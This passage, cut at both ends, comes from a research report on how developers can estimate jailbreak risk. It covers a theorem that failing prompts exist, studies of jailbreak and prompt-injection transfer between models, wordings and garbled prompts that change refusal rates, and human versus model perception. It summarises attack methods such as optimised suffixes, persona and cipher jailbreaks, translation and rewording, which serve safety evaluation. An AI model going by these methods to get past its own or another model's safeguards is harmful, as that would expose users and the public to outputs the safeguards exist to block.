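because the prompts that the search missed can only add to the total. Transluce has developed a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model shows a described behaviour, using agents trained to write realistic prompts, according to its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page. A lower bound can show that a behaviour is common enough to worry about, but a low value doesn't show that the behaviour is rare.

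### A proof that failing prompts exist

A mathematical argument can establish that failing prompts exist even when no search has found one. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved (P₋) and one well behaved (P₊):

P(text) = α × P₋(text) + (1 − α) × P₊(text)

Here α is the weight of the bad source before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training can make it very small. A prompt changes the weights, because text that is more typical of the bad source makes that source more likely to be the one producing the conversation:

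odds of the bad source after prompt s = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence of a prompt is 100 times as probable under the bad source as under the good one. Three sentences multiply the odds of the bad source by 100³, or a million, which makes the two sources equally likely. A fourth sentence raises the odds to 100 to 1 in favor of the bad source, and the model then behaves almost entirely like it.

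The theorem generalises this example. It assigns every sentence a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good, and assumes that the bad source's average score is at most some negative number γ. It then guarantees that some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, where ε is any small margin. The number of sentences needed is at most about

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

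where β is a minimum for the average logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' probabilities for each new sentence. In the example, β is log 100, or about 4.6. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives 4.3, so five sentences are enough. Making α a thousand times smaller adds only 1.5 to this figure.

The abstract states the result for any behaviour with a finite probability, but the theorem requires more. The bad source must have a weight above zero, behave badly after every possible prompt, and remain distinguishable from the good source however long the text becomes. The theorem also assumes that each sentence has a true score and that the model's parameters don't change. Its guarantee covers only the next sentence, not a whole answer.

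Without the extra assumptions, the theorem would fail for a model that writes a harmful sentence one time in a million, whatever the prompt. The harmful behaviour has a non-zero probability, but no prompt can make it more likely. The assumptions exclude this model because it contains no source that keeps behaving badly from one sentence to the next. Real models do respond to their prompts, so the assumptions are more plausible for them, but nobody has shown that they hold exactly.

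Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B. A real model doesn't separate naturally into two sources, so they trained another version of the model to behave badly and stand in for the bad source. Text from this version changed the original model's behaviour after about three sentences, close to the number they predicted from their estimates of α and β. However, the behaviours they tested were disagreeableness and opposition to immigration, which are much milder than giving dangerous instructions.

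Wolf and colleagues also extended the theorem to some common safeguards. A protective system prompt increases the prompt length needed to cause the failure in proportion to its own length. Generating n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds (log n)/β sentences, so choosing from 100 answers would add one sentence in the example. A strict limit on prompt length could in theory prevent the failure, but they estimated that only a few sentences are needed to cause it.

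The theorem's proof constructs failing prompts by drawing text from the bad source, which Wolf and colleagues acknowledge is not accessible in practice. A stand-in for that source can supply some examples, as in their experiment, but a developer can't use the theorem to list the other failing prompts or to check whether a particular prompt is one of them.

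## Whether one model's failures predict another's

Outside researchers who can't examine a proprietary model's parameters or activations can study an open model instead, but the open model's failures are useful evidence only if the proprietary model fails on similar prompts. Similarly, a developer that hasn't finished training a model may want to know whether the prompts that caused the previous version to produce harmful outputs will also work on the new one.

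A jailbreak "transfers" when a prompt that works on one model, the source, also works on another, the target. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) drew attention to this problem in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They optimised strings of characters on small open models, then added them to 388 harmful requests sent to commercial models, including ChatGPT and Claude. The strings often worked, though less often on Claude 2 than on the others.

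### Measuring transfer

The usual measure is the share of successful prompts that also succeed on the target:

transfer rate = prompts that succeed on both models / prompts that succeed on the source

Suppose researchers try 1,000 prompts on two models. The source fails on 200, the target fails on 100, and 60 of these prompts defeat both. The transfer rate is 60/200, or 30 per cent. To interpret it, the researchers need the target's base rate, which is 100/1,000, or 10 per cent. If the two models' failures were unrelated, about 20 of the 200 prompts would succeed on the target by chance. A source failure therefore makes a target failure three times as likely:

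lift = transfer rate / target's base rate = 0.30 / 0.10 = 3

In the other direction, the transfer rate is 60/100, or 60 per cent, and the base rate is 20 per cent. The lift is still 3, so by this measure each model's failures predict the other's equally well, although the transfer rate is double in this direction.

*It's a TRAP!* (2025) tested prompt injections, instructions hidden in material that a model reads, on models that browse the web and carry out tasks. Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 39.1 per cent for injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1. The paper concludes that the injections that defeat the strongest model are roughly a subset of those that defeat weaker ones. That may be right, but some asymmetry would appear even if the models' failures were unrelated. If one model failed on 40 per cent of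 all prompts and another on 5 per cent, prompts that defeated the second would also defeat the first 40 per cent of the time by chance, while prompts that defeated the first would defeat the second only 5 per cent of the time.

Ignoring the base rate of unsafe answers can also make transfer look stronger than it is. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) asks whether small models' failures could help protect large ones, and gives an example of a jailbreak for Llama-3-70B that also drew an unsafe answer from the much smaller OPT-125m. But OPT-125m has no safety training, so it might have answered the same request without the jailbreak.

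Random sampling lowers transfer rates. If a prompt has a 0.5 probability of eliciting harmful output from each of two identical models, and researchers try it once on each, a success on the first will transfer only half the time. The rate at which successful prompts succeed again on the source model is therefore a fair upper limit on the transfer rate.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on a public competition, found that attacks that succeeded against robust models tended to work on weaker ones, and that models from the same company, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, had similar weaknesses. In a later competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others. The paper warns that this may inflate the measured rate of transfer, because participants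 keep the attacks that work on several models.

### Similar models and strong jailbreaks

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) avoided that problem by giving every model the same prompts. They made 10,329 prompts by applying 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, then collected ten answers to each prompt from 20 open models. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

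A jailbreak's "strength" on the source model was its average StrongREJECT score (from 0 to 1) over the ten answers. It counted as a success on the target model if any of the ten answers scored at least 0.5. Nearly one prompt in five received scores of both 0 and 1.

To measure how similar two models were, Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model, taking the activations at the last token from a layer about 80 per cent of the way through. They then compared the two models' lists:

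similarity = neighbours on both lists / neighbours on at least one list

If the models share 50 of the 100 neighbours, the two lists contain 150 different prompts, and the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Unrelated lists would share about one neighbour. Similarity rarely exceeded 0.5, which corresponds to about 67 shared neighbours.

For each pair of models, the researchers calculated an AUC measuring how well a jailbreak's strength on one model (the source) ranked successes above failures on the other (the target), then averaged it over the two directions. The averages ranged from roughly 0.4 to 0.9, so the source's results were close to useless for some pairs and very informative for others. No pair with high similarity had a low AUC, but some pairs with low similarity had a high one. Similarity to a vulnerable model is therefore a reason to worry about a new model, but low similarity is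 only weak evidence that the same jailbreaks will fail on it.

The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there were only six of these, and three were versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. Models from one family share training data and safety methods as well as representations, so their common origin may explain part of the transfer. In an experiment on three pairs of models from different families, increasing the similarity of their representations also increased transfer, which is some evidence that similarity itself matters.

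The version published in 2026, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that persona-based jailbreaks transfer to other models far more often than those that put the request in a cipher. Its explanation is that ordinary language relies on representations that models share, whereas ciphers exploit quirks of particular models. Some models may also be unable to read the cipher.

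### When jailbreaks don't transfer

Optimised strings transfer less reliably than the early results suggested. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found inconsistent transfer across 13 open models. Models trained on preferences between answers were extremely hard to jailbreak, even with strings optimised directly on them, while models trained only on written examples were highly susceptible. When a string fails to transfer, the target may therefore be resistant to this kind of attack in general, rather than having different weaknesses from the source model.

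The clearest cases in which one model's failures don't predict another's involve images. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 40 models that take both images and text. An image optimised to jailbreak one model always worked on that model but had almost no effect on any other, even one with the same language model or image-processing component. Optimising an image on eight models at once didn't make it more effective on models outside the group.

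Some images did transfer partially between models that started from the same parameters and had overlapping training data. An image made for one of these models raised the harmfulness of the others' answers from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent on the model it was made for. Further training also weakened the effect of an image made for a model after one pass through its training data. After three passes, the model's answers scored about 40 per cent with the image and about 30 per cent without it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried hard to find transferable images and mostly failed, but they don't claim that such images are impossible.

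*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference between text and images by distinguishing changes to the input from changes to a model's internal representation. Suppose one model represents a text by two numbers, a and b, and calculates the score 3a + b. A second model stores the same numbers in reverse order and reverses the weights to match. Both models give every text the same score, so any text that causes one to fail also causes the other to fail. But adding 1 to the first stored number raises the first model's score by 3 and the second's by only 1.

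With thousands of numbers, a change to the representation transfers much worse. If the second model's representation is a random rotation of the first's, the most effective change for the first model has an average effect on the second of about

√(2 / (π × H))

times the original size, where H is the number of values in the representation. For H = 4,096, this is about 1.2 per cent, and half the time the effect is in the opposite direction.

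*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the study, argues that images resemble changes to the representation because each model has its own component for converting images into activations. To test this, Gupta and colleagues attacked language models with optimised lists of numbers in place of text. These attacks worked on the model they were optimised on but mostly failed on others. The researchers also optimised text strings on pairs of vision-language models and tried them on 14 others. The same string could succeed every time on one target and never on another, and transfer seemed better between models built on the same language model.

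The mathematical argument explains why text jailbreaks can transfer between models, but it assumes that two models respond identically to every text. How often jailbreaks transfer depends on how similarly real models respond.

### Models with the same training

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested how much two models differ when their developers train them the same way. They started with 75 models of 1 billion parameters, three for each of 25 collections of training text. The three models for a collection differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the order of the text. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models.

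They sent 3,212 jailbreak prompts to each model 20 times and measured how often it failed to refuse. For every pair of models, they calculated the correlation between these rates across the prompts. Random sampling lowers such correlations, so they corrected for it:

corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(reliability of first model × reliability of second model)

Reliability measures how consistent a model's rates are from one set of samples to another. If both models have a reliability of 0.9 and the measured correlation is 0.72, the corrected correlation is 0.72/0.9 = 0.8.

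| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that are also reliable on the other model |
|---|---|---|
| One run of initial training | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Training text, but not the run | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A jailbreak counts as reliable here if the model fails to refuse it at least 90% of the time. Some reliable jailbreaks would carry over to another model by chance, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages.

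The squared correlation is the share of the variation between prompts in one model that another model can account for. It is about 97 per cent for models from the same training run, 66 per cent for models from different runs on the same text, and 61 per cent for models trained on different text. Most of the drop comes from repeating the training, and changing the text adds little.

Sharing a seed makes models only slightly more similar. Chang and colleagues trained one model twice more from its original seed, and small differences in hardware calculations made the runs diverge. The average correlation between the resulting models was 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models trained on the same text from different seeds. What a model inherits is therefore mostly specific to one training run, and nobody could predict it from the training plan.

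Chance differences between training runs affect how attacks rank. Among 91 jailbreak templates, the most successful one on a model was also the most successful on another model 67 per cent of the time when both came from the same run, but 27 per cent of the time when they came from different runs on the same text. If a red team tests only one model, the best attack it reports may be specific to that model's training run.

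The average failure rate depended more on the training text, which accounted for about 49 per cent of the variation between models (confidence interval 12 to 70 per cent). The training text may therefore be more useful for predicting how often a model will fail than which prompts will make it fail.

The models had at most 1 billion parameters, and the study measured refusals rather than harmful answers. Its judge also missed many refusals, so the average rate of non-refusal fell from 52.8 per cent to 27.8 per cent after a correction based on human labels. The main result seems fairly robust to these errors, since two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses themselves and also found that models from the same run agreed more closely. The result also held for smaller models and with different safety data.

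### What to expect from a new model

Angell and colleagues argue that jailbreaks exploit representations that models share, rather than quirks of individual models. Chang and colleagues' results support part of this claim. The correlation between models trained on different text was still 0.779, and on the 10 per cent of prompts where one model failed most often, a model trained on different text failed about 92 per cent as often. But all 150 models had the same design and safety training, so models from different companies may have less in common.

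Much of the agreement also comes from templates that work on nearly every model and requests that nearly every model answers. When Chang and colleagues removed these two effects from a subset of the prompts, the gap between the correlation for models from the same run and the correlation for models from different runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Angell and colleagues combined every method with every request, so general differences in difficulty probably helped their predictions too.

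Both explanations could be correct, because chance differences between training runs may change a model's representations. If they do, the similarity measure should detect the changes, and among models trained on the same text, the pairs with the most similar activations should fail on the most similar sets of prompts. If those pairs don't, similarity would identify families of models without explaining why one model fails on a prompt that another in its family refuses.

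Both explanations predict that most old jailbreaks will still work on a new version built on the same initial training run. The evidence comes from models whose safety training differed only in the order of the examples, so changing the safety training itself could produce larger differences.

If a developer retrains a model from scratch, the shared-representation account predicts that strong jailbreaks will keep working to the extent that the new model's activations resemble the old one's. The developer can measure this resemblance with harmless prompts. The accident account predicts that the new model will also have failures of its own, even if the developer changes nothing. In Chang and colleagues' study, about 39 per cent of the prompts that reliably defeated one model did not reliably defeat another trained on the same text in a separate run. A developer who tested the new model only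 with the old model's reliable jailbreaks would miss a similar share of the new model's reliable failures.

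## How people and models perceive the same input differently

Ordinary rewording can change a prompt's elicitation probability by a factor of many thousands, and text that means nothing to a person can affect a model much like a normal instruction. A developer who reuses old jailbreaks on a new model may therefore misjudge which untested prompts the results also cover if they decide by reading the prompts. People usually decide this way, assuming that a model will treat prompts with the same meaning alike and is more likely to refuse prompts that sound worse.

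### The same request in different words

A person who reads a request attends mainly to its meaning, while a model receives a sequence of tokens. Replacing a word with a synonym changes the sequence and can change the activations at that position and every later one. Training leads models to treat many paraphrases alike, but doesn't guarantee that they will do so for any particular pair.

A person also sees only part of the input. Zhao and colleagues found that template tokens, which users never see, affect whether a model refuses.

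Wording can have a large effect, as the paraphrases that Angell and colleagues used for their forecasts show. xAI's model Grok-3 wrote 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, but it refused to reword four other requests about biosecurity.

In the earlier example from Phi-4, the new wording raised the elicitation probability from about 9 in 10 million to 0.19. This reduced the average number of samples a tester would need to see one harmful output from about a million to about five.

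The 0.19 figure is the highest of 25 estimates, so it isn't typical of a single rewording. The highest estimate is also more likely to be too high by chance, but Angell and colleagues checked the worst rewordings with ordinary sampling and got similar results. The low estimate for the original wording is less certain, because importance sampling can miss some harmful answers. Even if it were a hundred times too low, the new wording would still be about 2,000 times as likely to produce a harmful output.

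One bad wording can also dominate the average. If the other 24 rewordings were all as safe as the original, the average over the 25 would be about

0.19 / 25 = 0.0076

which is some 8,000 times the original estimate. A test of one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often users will get a harmful answer when they ask the same thing in their own words.

Reading the 25 rewordings would probably not have revealed the dangerous one. The same rewording was the worst for Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B, but a different one was the worst for Llama-3.1-8B. For another request, the worst rewording was different for each of the three models. All of these read like questions an ordinary person might ask. Angell and colleagues describe the rewordings as generally equivalent in meaning, but a change of verb can make a request slightly milder, which may explain part of the effect.

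Translation changes the wording more drastically. In the experiment by Ifebi and colleagues, translating requests into languages with little training text made refusals much rarer, even though a bilingual reader would see the same request in both languages.

### Text that people can't read

Models can also respond similarly to prompts that look completely different to a person. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took 100 ordinary instructions, such as a request to describe how stars form, and searched for garbled prompts that would have the same effect on the model.

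For each instruction, Vicuna-7B, a small open model, generated 100 answers. A gradient-guided search then optimized a different prompt to make those answers as probable as possible. The most effective version of the search started from GPT-4's guess at the original instruction and replaced its tokens step by step. The resulting prompts were mostly jumbles of word fragments from several languages, although the published examples often kept a word or two that revealed the subject.

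To compare a new prompt with the original, Melamed and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

difference = average of [log P(answer | original prompt) − log P(answer | new prompt)]

The average covers answers that the model gives to the original prompt. It is zero only when both prompts lead to exactly the same distribution of answers. Suppose a model answers the original prompt with A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent of the time. A garbled prompt gives A 70 per cent and B 30 per cent, so with natural logarithms the difference is

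0.8 × log(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.03

If a readable paraphrase gives A 30 per cent and B 70 per cent, the same calculation gives 0.53. By this measure, the garbled prompt is much closer to the original than the paraphrase is.

In the real results, over all 100 instructions, the garbled prompt was closer to the original than GPT-4's readable guess 92 per cent of the time. In five published examples, GPT-4's guesses differed from the original by 12.9 to 19.4, and the garbled prompts by only 1.6 to 4.4. If these are natural logarithms, a typical answer to the original prompt is about a million times less probable after a prompt that differs by 14, and about 70 times less probable after one that differs by 4.3.

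The comparison somewhat favours the garbled prompts, because the search directly minimised this difference and GPT-4 did not. GPT-4's guesses also weren't always exact paraphrases. In one case, GPT-4 left out the number from a request for two ways to aerate soil.

The garbled prompts also worked on other models. GPT-4 rated how well each answer fitted the original instruction, on a scale from 1 to 3. On Vicuna-7B itself, 71 of the 100 prompts produced answers with the top rating. On 13 other models, the number ranged from 36 for Claude 3 Haiku to 75 for Gemini Pro, and Haiku was the only one below 50.

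The readable fragments left in the garbled prompts may explain some of this success, since a model can often guess what a user wants from one or two words. But replacing random tokens did more damage to the garbled prompts than to the originals, so the strange tokens seem to matter too. Restricting the search to common English words, or penalising unnatural text, made the prompts easier to read but brought them no closer to the originals.

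Still, people can partly understand garbled prompts. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec et al., 2024) examines machine-generated prompts for six language models of different sizes and families. The last token was often intelligible and strongly affected the model's output, and human experts could reliably identify the most influential tokens. But a program had already found these prompts, and identifying the important token in a working prompt is much easier than writing such a prompt or judging whether an unfamiliar garbled one will work.

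Some of the changes that Rakotonirina and colleagues made to these prompts had similar effects on ordinary text. They conclude that garbled prompts work because of how models process language in general. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) supports a similar view with a training experiment. The researchers replaced the instructions in LIMA, a small collection of instructions and good answers, with unreadable versions found by search. They trained three models on this version and compared each with a copy trained on the original. After training on the unreadable instructions, Llama-3-8B won 49.8 per cent of comparisons, Gemma-2-9B won 47.1 per cent and Llama-3-70B won 52.2 per cent, where 50 per cent would be a tie.

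The answers in the training data were still readable, so the models may have learned mostly from those, and the results alone don't prove that the models understood the instructions. The paper reports more direct evidence from other experiments that models filter out the irrelevant tokens in an unreadable text and combine the relevant ones to infer its meaning, well enough to answer ordinary questions about it.

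These studies mainly used harmless text, but optimised jailbreaks can contain the same kind of gibberish. A reviewer can easily see that such a prompt is odd and could reject it for that reason, but can't tell by reading it whether it would make the model produce a harmful output or have no effect.

### Images that mislead networks and people

The most detailed comparisons of people and neural networks involve images. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a network misclassify it. In one well-known example, adding faint noise to a photo of a panda makes a network label it a gibbon.

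People and networks may perceive the same image differently because networks rely on features that predict the correct label but do not define the object, and people may be much less sensitive to these features. Ilyas and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2019, and *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) summarises it. Suppose a faint texture appears in 90 per cent of the cat photographs in a training set and in 10 per cent of the dog photographs. A network that relies on the texture will usually be right. If someone adds the texture to a photograph of a dog, the network may answer "cat", while a person still sees a dog.

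Adversarial images can sometimes mislead people too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for about a fifteenth of a second each and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered some photographs to make ten networks choose the wrong class, changing each pixel by at most 32 out of 255 intensity levels. As a control, they added the same alteration upside down, which had almost no effect on two other test networks.

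Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 made more errors on the altered photographs than on the originals, and 22 made more than on the controls. In another test, people had to choose between two classes when the photograph showed neither. For example, they might have to choose "cat" or "dog" for a photograph of an aeroplane that had been altered to make networks classify it as a dog. People chose the targeted class more often than chance would predict, so the alteration did more than make the picture harder to see. With unlimited time, people generally recognised the original object.

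The first experiment reported by Veerabadran and colleagues appears to use the same data as the other paper, so the two papers are not independent evidence on this point. Veerabadran and colleagues estimate that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the controls (95 per cent confidence interval). In their later experiments, which are new, people could take as much time as they wanted.

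In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people saw two slightly different versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. Some of the photographs showed something unrelated, such as an omelette. The alterations changed each pixel by at most 2 to 16 levels. On average, people chose the version that a network would favour 53 to 55 per cent of the time in one experiment and 55 to 57 per cent in the other two.

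Networks responded to the alterations much more strongly than people did. With the smallest alteration, people in one experiment made the predicted choice on 52 per cent of trials, while a network that the researchers hadn't used to design the alterations made it on 85.3 per cent. People and networks therefore share some sensitivity to these patterns, but the human response is so weak that a person can tell almost nothing about what a network will do by looking at one picture.

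In a further experiment, people compared alterations from two kinds of network. They preferred those from a network based on self-attention, a method originally developed for language, over those from a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring parts of the image. The preference was 10 to 13 percentage points above chance. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that the self-attention network relies more on shapes, as people do. The experiment shows that the gap between people and networks can vary with the network's design, but it doesn't show that language models which use attention read text as people do.

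### Guessing the network's answer

People can predict a network's mistake without making the same mistake themselves. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had labeled some pictures in surprising ways and asked them to guess the labels. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 people in total, using images that other researchers had created only to fool networks.

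In the first experiment, people saw abstract patterns that a network had classified as familiar objects and chose between the network's label and a random one. They picked the network's label 74 per cent of the time. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines will classify images.

They mostly reported the share of people who did better than chance, which doesn't show how much better. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed their data and calculated how often the average person agreed with the network:

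| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, two labels | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static, eight options | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine options | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
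| Altered three-dimensional objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The task with 48 labels shows how much the two measures can differ. Someone who guesses at random on 48 pictures will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted people with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half the people with exactly one match. By this standard, 45 per cent of people guessing at random would have counted as agreeing with the network. None of the 335 participants across the two versions of this task matched the network on half the pictures.

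How often people agreed with the network also depended on the other labels they were offered. Dujmović and colleagues selected ten of the patterns and gave people four labels to choose from for each. People chose the network's label 49.8 per cent of the time when the wrong labels were random, but only 28.5 per cent of the time when the wrong labels shared an obvious feature with the picture, such as an orange curve. The second figure is barely above the 25 per cent expected by chance. The network had given its own label more than 99 per cent confidence, out of 1,000 possible labels.

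In another experiment, the researchers replaced the pictures with others made by the same method for the same labels. For the least recognisable pictures, participants agreed with the network less often than chance. They seem to have been making educated guesses from colours and simple shapes, which worked when only one of the labels fitted.

A person reading prompts may have a similar advantage when the comparison is easy. Given a plain harmful request and an elaborate role-play version of it, they might correctly guess which one is the jailbreak. Choosing among 25 similar rewordings is more like the harder version of the image task, because they all share the obvious clues.

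### Inputs that match only for the network

A network can process an image as equivalent to a photograph even when the image looks like noise to a person. Researchers call such inputs metamers. *MAME*, a study of human and machine vision, defines them as physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for ten image networks. They recorded a network's activations at one stage as it processed a photograph, then started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the activations at that stage matched. Later stages receive only the output of earlier ones, so the network processed both images almost identically from that stage on and gave them the same label.

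The researchers asked two groups of 21 and 22 people to assign the images to one of 16 categories. People recognised many of the images made from early stages, but were close to chance on those from the latest stages. Similarly, when 20 listeners tried to identify words in sounds that matched real recordings for two speech networks, they did much worse if the researchers had matched a late stage.

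Changes to a network's training or design made its metamers easier for people to recognise. But in every network that Feather and colleagues tested, late-stage metamers remained much harder to recognise than natural images or sounds.

Other networks often failed to recognise the same metamers, and their success rates predicted how well people would recognise them. Much of the mismatch was therefore specific to the network the researchers had made the images for, rather than a general difference between people and machines. Chang and colleagues found something comparable in their jailbreak experiments, where models trained in separate runs on the same text had partly different failures.

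The garbled prompts in Melamed and colleagues' study are roughly the language equivalent of metamers, although they matched only the model's answers, not its activations, and did so approximately. Changes to an image can be too small to see, whereas a reader can usually see that two prompts differ and misjudges only how much the difference matters. The image networks also had to choose one label from a fixed list, while a chatbot can write any answer or refuse. The effect sizes from vision therefore don't carry over to language. But the vision experiments do show that a system can match people's judgements on ordinary inputs while using different features to reach them, and the rewording results are what we would expect if language models did the same.

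### Generalising from a few answers

Most people who use a chatbot see how it handles a few questions and form an opinion about how it will handle the rest. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people do this.

Vafa and colleagues asked participants to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements about questions from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and moral reasoning. They didn't tell participants which model they were judging.

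For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the second answer did not change people's estimates. When estimates did change, they changed in fairly consistent ways. BERT, a small language model from 2018, predicted which pairs would change people's estimates with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a predictor that used only whether the model's previous answer was correct. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. For random pairs, BERT's predicted probability that a person would change their estimate averaged 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one.

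These inferences could be badly wrong. In some cases, seeing Llama-2 70B answer one question correctly made people more confident that it would answer another, which it then failed. For example, it calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed a basic arithmetic problem. It also correctly tracked which positions football players had swapped, then failed a problem with almost the same wording.

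Such errors can make a more capable model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its users know this and ask it nothing else. All its answers will be right. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler, so its users assume it can do all three. If they ask equal numbers of each kind of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

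To measure the problem, Vafa and colleagues compared people's estimated beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. For a belief b that the model will be right, the score before scaling is

b if the answer is right, and α × (1 − b) if it is wrong

A larger α puts more weight on avoiding misplaced trust, as a cautious user would. Such a user relies on the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α), so α = 99 gives a threshold of 99 per cent. GPT-4 had the highest score (0.569) at a threshold of 50 per cent but the lowest (0.379) at 99 per cent, where Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, had the highest (0.392).

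Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences, because people become overconfident in them, but the difference they found was small. At the 99 per cent threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model's wrong answers. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people's estimated belief in it was about 62 per cent on the questions it got wrong, compared with about 61 per cent for Alpaca. The BERT predictor estimated these beliefs, and the test used only 500 pairs of questions.

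The stronger result is that people gave about 60 per cent belief to wrong answers from every model tested. All eight models are now old, and users may since have learned more about what such systems can do. Vafa and colleagues expect how people generalise to change with experience, and recommend repeating the survey over time.

### Forecasting refusals and jailbreaks

The survey included no harmful requests, and studies in which people predict refusals or jailbreaks are hard to find. But there is some evidence about the clues people would probably use.

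How often a model refuses harmless requests appears to be a poor guide to how often it complies with harmful ones, although a user who sees a chatbot refuse harmless questions might assume that it is also strict with harmful ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared the two rates across 21 models and found a correlation of −0.032, which is practically zero. Llama-3-8B fit the user's assumption, refusing 11.12 per cent of harmless requests and complying with only 0.30 per cent of harmful ones, but other models did not.

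A sample of 21 models is too small to support the paper's conclusion that a model's refusal rate provides essentially no information about its vulnerability. The approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible. Still, a few unnecessary refusals are clearly weak evidence that a model will handle dangerous requests safely.

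The words of a request can help predict whether a model will refuse it. In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023), a classifier that saw only the user's question predicted whether an early version of ChatGPT would refuse to answer. It was right for 76 per cent of 985 hand-labelled questions. If ChatGPT had refused 70 per cent of these questions, however, always predicting a refusal would have been nearly as accurate. ChatGPT's responses also ranged from full compliance to full refusal, so some of the classifier's errors may come from forcing intermediate answers into two classes.

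A program found those clues by comparing many questions and answers. People may not know which words matter, and even Zhang and colleagues guessed wrong about which kinds of words would make models refuse less.

Human testers did better than the best model attackers in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, and people have invented strategies that automated searches usually miss. Their intuition about how a model interprets a conversation helps them decide what to try.

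Testers can succeed without being good forecasters, however, because they see the model's answer and try again. Suppose each of a tester's ideas has a 5 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 60 ideas works is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

The tester will usually find a jailbreak, even though only one idea in 20 works. Experience may help testers predict which ideas will work. In Zhou and Firestone's experiment with images like television static, people's guesses improved over just eight trials, although the researchers didn't tell them which guesses were correct. Professional red-teamers get much more practice and find out whether each attempt worked.

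A test of people's forecasting skill would need to collect their predictions before they see the answer. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses a suitable procedure, although the models themselves make the predictions. A model first predicts whether it will refuse a request, and rates its confidence and the request's harmfulness from 1 to 5. It then receives the same request in a new conversation, with no record of its prediction, and the researchers classify the response. The test has 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, ranging from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and two paraphrases of each.

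People could make the same predictions about the same 900 prompts. The borderline requests would be the most informative, since almost anyone can predict the response to a plainly safe question. The paraphrases would show whether people can tell when a change of wording will turn a refusal into an answer. To also test forecasts of elicitation probability, researchers would need to collect many answers to each prompt instead of one.

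## When test inputs differ from inputs in use

A test can measure a model's failure rate accurately and still give a poor forecast, because the model may receive different inputs after release. Statisticians call this "distribution shift". For example, the extreme-value forecasts of Jones and colleagues apply only if the prompts in use come from the same population as the test prompts.

### A small share of untested prompts

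Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, and tests correctly show that ordinary prompts produce a harmful output one time in a million. The forecast is one harmful output a day. After release, one prompt in a thousand comes from a population that nobody tested, and these prompts produce a harmful output 1 per cent of the time. The expected daily total is now

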